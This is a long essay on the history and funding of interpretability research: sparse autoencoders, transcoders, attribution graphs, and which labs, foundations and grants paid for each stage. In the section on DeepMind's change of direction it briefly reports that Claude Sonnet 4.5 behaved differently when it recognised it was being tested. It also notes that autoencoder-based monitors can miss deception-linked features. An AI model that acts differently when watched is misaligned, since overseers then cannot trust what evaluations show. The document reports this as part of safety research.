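The autoencoder recovered almost all the true features. This surprised the three researchers a little, because an autoencoder can in principle rebuild the activations well from the wrong features. The penalty had to be within a range of roughly a factor of ten, but the dictionary size mattered less and could be up to eight times larger than the true number of features.

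Sharkey, Braun and Millidge could not tell whether they had found real features in a small language model, because the results looked too different from their results on artificial data. They published anyway so that other people could start on the problem. They had little time for it afterwards, and a short update covered only a tiny model with 64 neurons in the layer they studied.

Conjecture had presented the report as part of the company's work, so it very probably paid for it from its own budget. The code was proprietary, so outsiders rebuilt the experiment with artificial data and released code that anyone could use, as *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* describes. By then all three researchers had left Conjecture.

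### Five authors, several payers

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Robert Huben were among those who partly replicated Conjecture's work. The three then joined Aidan Ewart and Sharkey to try the method on Pythia, a family of open language models. Their preprint came out in September 2023.

To judge thousands of features, the group used a scoring method from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages on which a feature is active and describes what the feature responds to. GPT-3.5 then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, the autoencoder's features scored well above single neurons and directions from other methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last one.

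The results were mixed, which an average can hide. Scores for the first five features in one dictionary ranged from 0.57, for a feature that GPT-4 linked mainly to the number 5, to −0.11, for one it described as "actions performed by a subject or object". The second description was useless for predicting when the feature would be active.

Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the model's behaviour, using Redwood's indirect-object task. They ran the model on a sentence and on a version with a different recipient, and then moved the activations of the first run towards those of the second, one feature at a time:

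x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) · fⱼ

where c and c̄ are the coefficients in the two runs and the sum covers only the chosen features. They needed fewer changes to reach a given effect with the autoencoder's features than with principal components. This is better evidence than the scores, because GPT-4 played no part in it.

The autoencoders still lost a lot of information. When the group replaced the activations in one layer of the smallest Pythia model with the autoencoder's reconstructions, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which means the model became much worse at predicting text.

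For once, the acknowledgments settle most of the funding:

- The Long-Term Future Fund supported Riggs.
- Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy.
- The MATS training programme "greatly helped" Cunningham, with money from AI Safety Support.
- CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, gave EleutherAI the computing for the project.
- OpenAI provided the credits for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The acknowledgments list no funder for Ewart or Sharkey. Sharkey lists his affiliation as Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that probably paid for his time. Ewart lists EleutherAI and the Bristol AI Safety Centre, but neither affiliation shows who funded him.

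The support from CoreWeave and OpenAI is hard to classify. It resembles a donation, because both companies gave something of value to outsiders, but the paper doesn't describe the terms, and a company may hope for publicity or future customers. A training run took less than an hour on a single graphics processor, so salaries and stipends probably cost much more than the computing.

The preprint lists Cunningham first and marks him, Ewart and Riggs as equal contributors. The conference version (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) lists Huben first. Someone who looked up only the first author's funding would find MATS for one version and Open Philanthropy for the other.

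### The dispute over EleutherAI's credit

EleutherAI lists *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* among its own papers, and its head cited the paper in a forum discussion as an example of EleutherAI's interpretability research. Another participant objected that people at Apollo Research had, as far as they knew, done most of the work, and that EleutherAI had only supplied computing, as OpenAI had supplied credits.

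EleutherAI's head replied that Cunningham had opened a thread in the organisation's channel for community projects in June, and that the work had moved there. Volunteers on such projects may list EleutherAI as an affiliation, and three of the five authors had done so. The participant who had objected agreed that this was worth mentioning.

The objection overstated Apollo's role, since only Sharkey lists it. EleutherAI's claim to have hosted the project seems fair, but nothing in the acknowledgments suggests that it paid any of the three a salary, and the computing came from CoreWeave. EleutherAI's larger contribution was probably its earlier work training the Pythia models and compiling the Pile, the collection of text on which the group trained its autoencoders.

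The same discussion mentioned a grant of $2.6 million over three years, which Open Philanthropy had recommended to EleutherAI for interpretability. EleutherAI's head listed the paper as one of the projects that had interested Open Philanthropy's staff when the two organisations discussed the grant. As with Wattenberg and Conmy, the research probably helped to attract the money rather than being funded by it. Huben's Open Philanthropy grant was separate, and the acknowledgments don't give its size.

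### Anthropic's one-layer model

Anthropic published its own version, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on 4 October 2023, a few weeks after the preprint. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activations, at least 160 times as many as Cunningham and colleagues used in a typical run.

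The team looked most closely at a dictionary of 4,096 features. Some responded to Arabic script, some to DNA sequences and others to base64, a way of writing binary data as text. To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, they compared three values of the model's loss:

share recovered = (L(removed) − L(rebuilt)) / (L(removed) − L(normal))

L(removed) is the loss without the MLP's activations, L(rebuilt) is the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction in their place, and L(normal) is the loss of the unmodified model. The share was 79% for this dictionary and 94.5% for a run with 131,072 features. Bricken and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers, because the remaining loss may depend on a very large number of rare features.

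They also noticed that features split as the dictionary grows. One feature responded to base64 in a dictionary of 512 features, but three did in a dictionary of 4,096. Of those three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third puzzled the team until they decoded the text and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary characters. None of them had been looking for that distinction, which is perhaps the best argument for the method, since a researcher who starts with a concept can only find that concept.

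Splitting is also a problem because the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size a researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues suspect that a true set of features exists and that small dictionaries summarize it, but they admit that the question may have no right answer.

All 24 authors list Anthropic as their only affiliation, so the company almost certainly paid for the work. Its researchers acknowledge that Anthropic did not invent the method alone, and they credit Sharkey and his colleagues for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was treating them as one option among several. The groups also exchanged ideas. Trenton Bricken commented on Conjecture's report before it came out and later replicated its results, and four of the five people who wrote the September preprint gave feedback on Anthropic's paper.

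### Why companies took over

Bricken and colleagues predicted what would happen next. They considered an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as large, which has a million features. The encoder and decoder each need 10,000 numbers per feature, so the autoencoder has

2 × 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 20 billion parameters

for just one layer. Many features are also rare, and learning them may take a substantial part of the model's original training text. The team thought that training an autoencoder could even end up costing more than training the model. They saw a bright side for companies like theirs, because much of interpretability would turn into an engineering problem of a kind that such companies were good at.

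In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported on autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described one with 16 million features for GPT-4. That summer, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total. It covers every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and some layers of the largest.

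Two of the companies also changed the method to avoid shrinkage. OpenAI's version keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the others to 0. DeepMind's, called JumpReLU, keeps every coefficient above a threshold that it learns for each feature. In the earlier example, with x = (3, 0.2), keeping only the largest coefficient would keep the full 3 and drop the 0.2. The error would be 0.04, compared with 0.29 under the strong penalty, for the same number of active features.

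Cost only partly explains why the source of funding changed. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were closed models, and only their developers could read the activations, so a foundation could not have paid an independent researcher to do this work, however large the grant.

Donors had nonetheless paid for some of the preparation. Cunningham, whom MATS had supported in 2023, co-wrote Anthropic's paper the following year. Tom Lieberum, first author of the Gemma Scope paper, had been an independent researcher when he worked with Nanda on modular addition. Both companies hired people who had learned interpretability elsewhere, though this does not mean that donors paid directly for the later work.

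### What Gemma Scope gave outsiders

Of the three projects, Gemma Scope was the most useful to people outside the companies. Anyone can download both the Gemma 2 models and the weights of DeepMind's autoencoders. OpenAI published code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, but outsiders can't run GPT-4 themselves, so they can't repeat the main experiment.

With Gemma Scope, a student with one graphics processor can load a Gemma 2 model, look up which features are active on a sentence, and change them. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets people browse the features without running anything. DeepMind estimated that Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computing used to train the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Few universities could have afforded that, so Google's spending supported the work of everyone who has since used the autoencoders.

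Outsiders also used the release to criticise the method. *AxBench*, the Stanford benchmark on which steering with autoencoder features did worse than simple alternatives, took those features from Gemma Scope. The test would have been much harder to run if DeepMind had not released the autoencoders.

### Do the features belong to the model?

An autoencoder finds features in almost anything, so researchers need to know whether those features reflect what the model has learned. Anthropic tested this in 2023 by randomly shuffling the weights of its trained transformer and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the features it found responded to a single token. The team could make little sense of the others and concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

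*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), by a group at the University of Bristol, reported that the usual measures of sparse autoencoder quality were broadly similar for trained and randomly initialized transformers, across model sizes and layers.

The two findings can be reconciled because Anthropic's researchers read and judged the features themselves, while the later result concerns numerical measures. If a random network can do about as well on those measures, a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects anything about the trained model. The features of trained models may still be meaningful. Bricken and colleagues had provided better evidence than any score when they switched some features off, fixed others at high values, and found that the model's output changed as they had predicted from their interpretations.

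According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features stay the same when researchers repeat the training with different random numbers. Common, clear features tend to survive, but rare ones usually don't. Anthropic had reported more encouraging results for features from two separately trained one-layer models, where the median correlation between a feature and its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But a median gives little information about the worst matches, and rare features are often the ones safety researchers most want to find.

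Absorption is a further problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are, so the general feature may not activate on "short" even though the word starts with S. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss the word, with no sign of an error.

### DeepMind changes direction

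In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team had tested classifiers for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple linear classifier trained directly on the activations did better than classifiers that used autoencoder features, especially on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in the training data. The team decided to make research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

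This is strong evidence against using the features to monitor for a known danger. Someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts can train a classifier to detect them, and has little reason to limit it to features that an autoencoder found for another purpose. The result is weaker evidence against using autoencoders for their original purpose, which was to find things nobody had thought to label. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend supervised methods for concepts a researcher has already chosen, and regard exploration as the task autoencoders were designed for.

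The disagreement is partly about how much exploration is worth. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind argued for "pragmatic interpretability", which no longer aims for a complete understanding of a model. They argued that researchers should instead choose tasks that can be tested on today's models and are likely to help make later ones safe, then use whatever method works, even if it never looks inside the model. One of the survey's examples comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested, so researchers used a steering vector to suppress that recognition and see how the model behaved without it. They did this without fully explaining how the model recognised a test.

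Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on GPT-4's features, drew a different lesson from the people who had scaled up autoencoders at DeepMind. He argued in the same year for the older goal of understanding models completely, because partial understanding can't rule out a hidden danger. He accepted that current tools fall far short and proposed starting with lenient tests and making them stricter as methods improve.

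DeepMind continued some work on autoencoders, and in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models. The first author was Callum McDougall, who had worked on copy suppression with support from MATS.

Barez and colleagues take a position between the two camps in their 2026 survey. They still treat sparse autoencoders as a standard tool, but advise researchers to present the features as one approximate way of dividing up the activations, not as the model's true features. They also warn that a model may have a feature linked to deception even if researchers search an autoencoder for one and find none, because the autoencoder is only an imperfect copy of part of the model.

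### Who raised the doubts

Some of the most damaging evidence against sparse autoencoders came from DeepMind, which had spent heavily on Gemma Scope. Its negative results are more believable because it had an obvious interest in Gemma Scope's success. Anthropic's researchers had listed several weaknesses of the method by 2023, including that there was no satisfactory way to tell whether an autoencoder was working, but the company continued to build on it.

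EleutherAI is a similar case on a smaller scale. Its researchers Paulo and Belrose did the work on repeated training runs that Barez and colleagues cite. Open Philanthropy's $2.6 million grant for interpretability may have helped pay for that work, but no evidence links the two. If it did, Open Philanthropy, which had supported one of the method's early authors, also paid for some of the criticism.

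Universities with no large investment in autoencoders, such as Stanford and Bristol, also raised doubts. They published their criticism in January 2025, about two months before DeepMind, one of the funders of autoencoder research, published its own. It was easier for DeepMind to be frank because it had other methods to turn to. A researcher living on a six-month grant to improve autoencoders might have found it harder to conclude that they were not worth improving.

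### Attribution by stage

| Stage | Direct payer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning on BERT, 2021 | Facebook's lab budget and academic funds | *Inferred* from affiliations. The split is *not established*. |
| Interim report, 2022 | Conjecture's lab budget | *Inferred* from the report's description as Conjecture's work |
| Autoencoders on Pythia, 2023 | Philanthropic grants for Riggs and Huben, and philanthropic support through MATS for Cunningham. Computing from CoreWeave and credits from OpenAI. | *Stated* |
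| The other two authors of that paper | Apollo Research for Sharkey, unknown for Ewart | *Inferred* for Sharkey, *not established* for Ewart |
| "Towards Monosemanticity", 2023 | Anthropic's lab budget | *Inferred* from affiliations |
| Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, 2024 | The lab budgets of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | *Inferred* from where the teams worked |
| DeepMind's negative results, 2025 | Google DeepMind's lab budget | *Inferred* from where the team worked |

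## Attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder identifies the features that are active in one layer, but it doesn't show how one feature leads to another or to the model's answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published a way to connect features across layers in a diagram called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

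### Imitating the MLP layers

MLPs are the main obstacle to following a feature through a transformer. A feature usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so its effect on a later feature depends on the rest of the text. A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP, predicting the layer's output from its input. It is much like a sparse autoencoder, except that an autoencoder reconstructs its own input.

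Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the activations of the features there are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(Enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

and the prediction for the MLP in layer ℓ is

y′(ℓ) = Σₖ≤ℓ Dec(k→ℓ) · a(k)

The transcoder learns the matrices Enc(ℓ) and Dec(k→ℓ). Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

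Letting features write to several layers makes the graphs shorter. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that single-layer transcoders tend to find the same feature again in every layer. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged these into features in the first layer. But the real model may build up "Copenhagen" gradually over many layers, and the graph would then hide this.

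Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's predictions produces what Anthropic calls the replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the replacement's top next-token prediction matched the original's 50% of the time. The test used only tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the two probably agree more often on ordinary text.

### One graph for one prompt

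A replacement that agrees only half the time is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. At each layer and token, they add whatever the transcoder's prediction missed. Each of these corrections appears in the graph as an error node.
3. They fix the attention patterns, and the rescaling between layers, at the values from the original run.

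The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. With attention and rescaling fixed and the MLPs replaced, the effect of one feature on the input of another is also linear:

effect of s on t = a(s) · w(s→t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the earlier feature, s. The weight w(s→t) sums all the paths from the output of s to the input of t, either directly along the residual stream or through attention heads. The effects on t add up to its total input, so one can calculate exactly how much each source contributed.

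Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". With made-up numbers, suppose that a "say Austin" feature receives 5 from a "Texas" feature, 3 from "say a capital", 1 directly from "Dallas" and 1 from error nodes. The shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose also that "Texas" gets 0.8 of its own input from "Dallas". The total influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" is then

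0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5

and most of it goes through "Texas". For a whole graph, one puts the shares in a matrix A and adds up the paths of every length:

influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers keep only the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the answer, then remove the weaker connections among them. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections. The researchers then group similar features by hand, such as several that respond to "Texas" in different contexts.

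### From Dallas to Austin

In the real graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Together, the two groups promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with some memorization.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked the graph against Haiku itself. They chose the labels and groups of features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

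They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, this swap should not have produced California's capital. This is the best evidence for the two steps because it concerns the real model's output.

Effects on other features are weaker evidence. The researchers hold activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects before that layer must agree with the graph. They also suppress features by giving them negative values, which the features never normally have, so the effects may be larger than those of switching the features off.

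### Rhymes and sums

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise rhymes, writing most of a line before looking for a last word that fits.

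Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed which word Haiku was likely to end on, but only when the researchers did it at the line break. This is evidence that Haiku planned the word rather than improvising it, and it is more convincing because the researchers had expected improvisation. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

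Haiku also uses more than one process at once to add. For 36 + 59, some features compute that the answer ends in 5 and others that it is around 92, and together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit that pattern, so such results are easy to overinterpret.

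The graph also contains features for particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9. There is a mathematical reason for them. A feature's input from two numbers is a sum, u(a) + v(b), and

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and the model needs something like a lookup table in between. Ameisen and colleagues think their account is compatible with other research that found rotations like those in Nanda's toy network in larger models.

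### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so they show that Haiku can plan ahead or reason in two steps, but not how often it does.

Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For example, it misses part of what induction heads do. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later has the word "Aunt" again, the graph shows that Haiku outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that Haiku attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came just before it, although Anthropic had explained this step in small models in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that one might see this as a regression. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War,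 the graph showed Haiku picking out option B but not how it determined that B was right.

Error nodes are a second gap. They affect other nodes, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what had led to the refusal. This matters for safety because people who want to misuse a model often write in unusual ways.

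Features can also be too narrow. The researchers found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping features by hand helps, but it takes time and involves judgement.

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly while calculating it differently. The researchers changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph therefore provides hypotheses that the researchers still have to test on the real model.

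### Anthropic's costs

The two papers have the same 27 authors, and both list Anthropic as the only affiliation. The acknowledgments in *Circuit Tracing* credit Anthropic's training teams with producing both models and its systems team with supporting the computing cluster. By this account, the company provided the models and the computing. It almost certainly paid the salaries too.

Ameisen and colleagues don't give the cost of the transcoder for Haiku, but they estimate the computing for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models:

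| Model | Features | Training tokens | Hours on one Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 |

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, these runs would cost about $630 and $11,500. A university group could afford either.

The largest run for Haiku used about 16 billion tokens and six times as many features as the second Gemma run. If Haiku had the same number and width of layers as that Gemma model, the run would have taken around 120,000 hours and cost roughly $370,000 at the same price. This estimate is rough because Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, and it leaves out smaller runs, failed runs and the salaries of a large team.

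Haiku is a closed model, like Claude 3 Sonnet, so only Anthropic could realistically have paid for this result. Outsiders can explore the graphs Anthropic put online but can't make new ones for Haiku.

The 27 authors include Hoagy Cunningham and Callum McDougall, both of whom MATS had supported earlier.

### Transcoders and a conversation with Anthropic

Ameisen and colleagues write that the core logic of their graphs is essentially the same as in earlier work by two PhD students and Neel Nanda. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained single-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small and on two Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They showed that the effect of one feature on a later one at the same token splits into two factors:

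effect = activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder direction · the later feature's encoder direction)

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is fixed after training, so it gives information about the model's general behaviour. For instance, the three researchers could tell that a feature responded to Polish surnames without looking at any text, by comparing the feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

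As a test, the researchers picked features at random and tried to work out what each one does from its connections alone, without reading the passages that activate it. One feature took input from features for surnames, years, opening brackets and semicolons. They guessed that it responds to semicolons between academic citations, then read the passages and found they were right. Guessing first avoids the usual risk that researchers read the examples and then find a circuit to match.

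In another blind test, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features interpretable. The difference is too small to mean much, but it suggests that transcoder features are no less interpretable.

Dunefsky and colleagues state their funding in detail. AI Safety Support gave a grant to Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski. The Long-Term Future Fund supported Dunefsky, and a US National Science Foundation graduate fellowship supported Chlenski. Yale University provided the computing. The statement doesn't cover Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind.

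Dunefsky and colleagues got their idea partly from Anthropic, where researchers had suggested transcoders earlier without exploring them in detail. They also thank Joshua Batson, the last-named author and contact for *Circuit Tracing*, for the conversation that inspired them to investigate. They developed the suggestion into a working method with money from donors, a public agency and a university, and Anthropic's staff then extended it.

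Anthropic might have developed transcoders without this research, since its own staff had already thought of them. It still added substantially to the research, with features that write to several layers, more thorough pruning, and enough computing power to study a commercial model.

### Sparse feature circuits and the Northeastern grants

Marks, Rager and colleagues built graphs out of sparse autoencoder features in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), a year before Anthropic's papers. They also included the autoencoders' errors as nodes, as Anthropic later did with its transcoder's errors. They studied the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, on sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because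 a single error node can carry a lot of unexplained information.

In their most practical experiment, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced set of biographies, its accuracy was only 61.9%. They found 67 features that the classifier relied on, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and switched those off. Accuracy rose to 88.5%, and to 93.1% after further training on the original biographies. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 93.0%. The method required no balanced training data, but a person had to inspect all 67 features.

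Samuel Marks, one of the two lead authors, was a postdoctoral researcher in David Bau's group at Northeastern University. An Open Philanthropy grant supported him, according to the acknowledgments, though his affiliation alone suggests academic funding. This is almost certainly the grant that Open Philanthropy lists as *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, which provided $116,072 in September 2023 for a postdoctoral position for Marks in Bau's laboratory. The topic matches, and the grant was made six months before the paper came out.

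Bau's group also received two larger grants, which Open Philanthropy recommended for his research on interpreting large language models. The first was $562,128 over two years, apparently in November 2022, and the second was $1,095,017 over two years, in 2024. The three grants add up to $1,773,217, not counting the April 2022 award to Bau. The November 2022 grant covered the months in which the group did this work, but the 2024 grant may have come too late to fund it.

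Marks and colleagues also thank Open Philanthropy for a joint grant to Bau and Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. They don't give its date or amount, so it may be one of these grants or a separate one.

Among the other authors, Can Rager, who listed himself as independent, lived at least partly on grants from Manifund's regrantors. The National Science Foundation supported Eric Michaud at MIT, and a Zuckerman fellowship supported Aaron Mueller, the other lead author. Belinkov also had money from the Israel Science Foundation and the Azrieli Foundation. Philanthropic grants therefore paid for a large share of the paper, though its title page lists three universities and one independent researcher.

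The paper fits the pattern of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for proposals. Its ideas are close to Anthropic's, and much of its funding came from a foundation through a university.

### Automating the search for circuits

The Redwood team had found its indirect-object circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated much of this work in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their program goes through the connections between heads and MLPs, replaces the activation on each with its value from an altered prompt, and removes the connection if this barely changes the model's output. It recovered most of several known circuits but tended to miss parts that work against the right answer, such as Redwood's negative name movers.

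The program is slow, because every connection needs its own run of the model, and GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 connections. Attribution patching, which Nanda had described on his website, estimates all the effects at once. If m is the measure of performance and e is the activation on a connection, the effect of changing e to e′ is approximately

(e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

where the last term is the slope of m as e changes. Two ordinary runs and one backward run, the kind used in training, give the estimates for the whole model.

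Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that this shortcut recovered known circuits better than the slower program on two of three tasks. That was surprising because on the one task where they checked, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. Apparently, inaccurate estimates can still rank connections well enough. Marks and colleagues used the same approach with a more accurate estimate to find their feature circuits.

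The slope is only an approximation because a real network is nonlinear between e and e′. On a given prompt, Anthropic's corrected replacement model is linear between features until a feature crosses its activation threshold, so the sums there are exact. The uncertainty is instead about whether the replacement works the same way as the model it imitates.

Redwood helped to pay for the automated search. Conmy and colleagues say that the work would have been impossible without the support of Redwood's REMIX programme, but not how much of that support was money. Redwood's income came almost entirely from donors, so any money it gave was very probably philanthropic. Hofvarpnir Studios, FAR AI and the company Conjecture supplied computing power.

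The paper by Syed and colleagues grew out of a hackathon run by ARENA, a training programme, and names no funder. Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland, and Rager and Arthur Conmy listed themselves as independent. Conmy's grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered these months, but nothing links it to this paper. It is *not established* who paid for Nanda's original post.

All of this research used small models that anyone can download, and a student with access to university computers could have run most of it. This partly explains why the acknowledgments list so many small grants and fellowships.

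### The open version

On 29 May 2025, two months after publishing its papers, Anthropic released software for making attribution graphs of open models. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme led the project together with an outside organisation, Decode Research. Neuronpedia hosts the website for exploring the graphs.

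The software library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the effects between features, displays the graph and lets users test the graph by changing features. It requires a model that already has transcoders. Anyone with such a model can repeat the whole procedure without Anthropic's permission, though not on Claude.

Anthropic runs the fellowship, so it probably paid for the participants' work, even though they were not ordinary staff (*inferred*). If so, Anthropic funded most of the library from its lab budget and then gave it away. It is *not established* who paid for Decode Research's share or for running Neuronpedia.

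### Work on open models since then

Outside researchers soon trained their own cross-layer transcoders. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used them to study how models handle several languages. Its list of supporters is unusually long and includes the German research ministry, Canadian public bodies, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation. EleutherAI provided computing power for some of the experiments. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, and its AI Safety Fund also supported the work.

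*CLT-Forge* (March 2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders and making attribution graphs, had many of the same funders, including Coefficient Giving.

Three of these funders have ties to Anthropic's first investors: the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn), Coefficient Giving (Dustin Moskovitz) and Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded. Their donations now help outsiders repeat and check the company's methods.

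In a smaller project, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) tried to reduce the manual work of reading the graphs. They thank Open Philanthropy for funding Gonçalo Paulo, who supervised. Giuseppe Birardi did most of the work, running the experiments and writing the first draft, but the acknowledgments don't show who supported him. Describing the paper as "funded by Open Philanthropy" would therefore be incomplete.

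Research on the older circuit methods also continued. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) takes account of where in a text each part of a circuit matters. Bau again had an Open Philanthropy grant, quite possibly the one from 2024. The Israel Science Foundation, the European Union and Google also supported the project, and Apple paid for one author's PhD fellowship. Google's money was a gift to researchers outside the company, so it was not a lab budget in the usual sense.

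In June 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies* proposed a way to reduce the errors that Syed and colleagues had noticed by correcting for some of the curvature. Tata Consultancy Services funded one author's fellowship at Carnegie Mellon University. Another author reports working independently and having "received no external funding or financial support". Such statements are rare, and this one is good evidence that the author personally paid for their share of the work.

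Cross-layer transcoders were still in use in August 2026, when *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* applied circuit tracing to linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

### Ingredients and finished result

| Work | Direct payer | Evidence | Who could repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated circuit discovery, 2023 | Redwood Research, with computing from three other organisations | *Stated*. That Redwood's money came from donors is *inferred*. | Anyone with modest computing |
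| Attribution patching | Unknown | *Not established* | Anyone with modest computing |
| Sparse feature circuits, 2024 | Open Philanthropy and Manifund's regrantors, with public grants and fellowships | *Stated* | Anyone who can train autoencoders for a small model |
| Transcoders, 2024 | AI Safety Support, the Long-Term Future Fund, the National Science Foundation and Yale | *Stated*. Nanda's share is *not established*. | A university group |
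| Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | Anthropic's lab budget | *Stated* for the models and computing, *inferred* for salaries | Only Anthropic |
| Open library, 2025 | Anthropic, through its fellowship | *Inferred*. The funding of Decode Research and Neuronpedia is *not established*. | Anyone, on open models that have transcoders |

Anthropic paid for the study of Haiku from its lab budget. Philanthropic grants, academic funds and Redwood's programme paid for earlier methods that Anthropic's researchers used or improved, but not for the study itself. Anthropic had also funded some of the earlier work, including its own research on sparse autoencoders and the first suggestion of transcoders.
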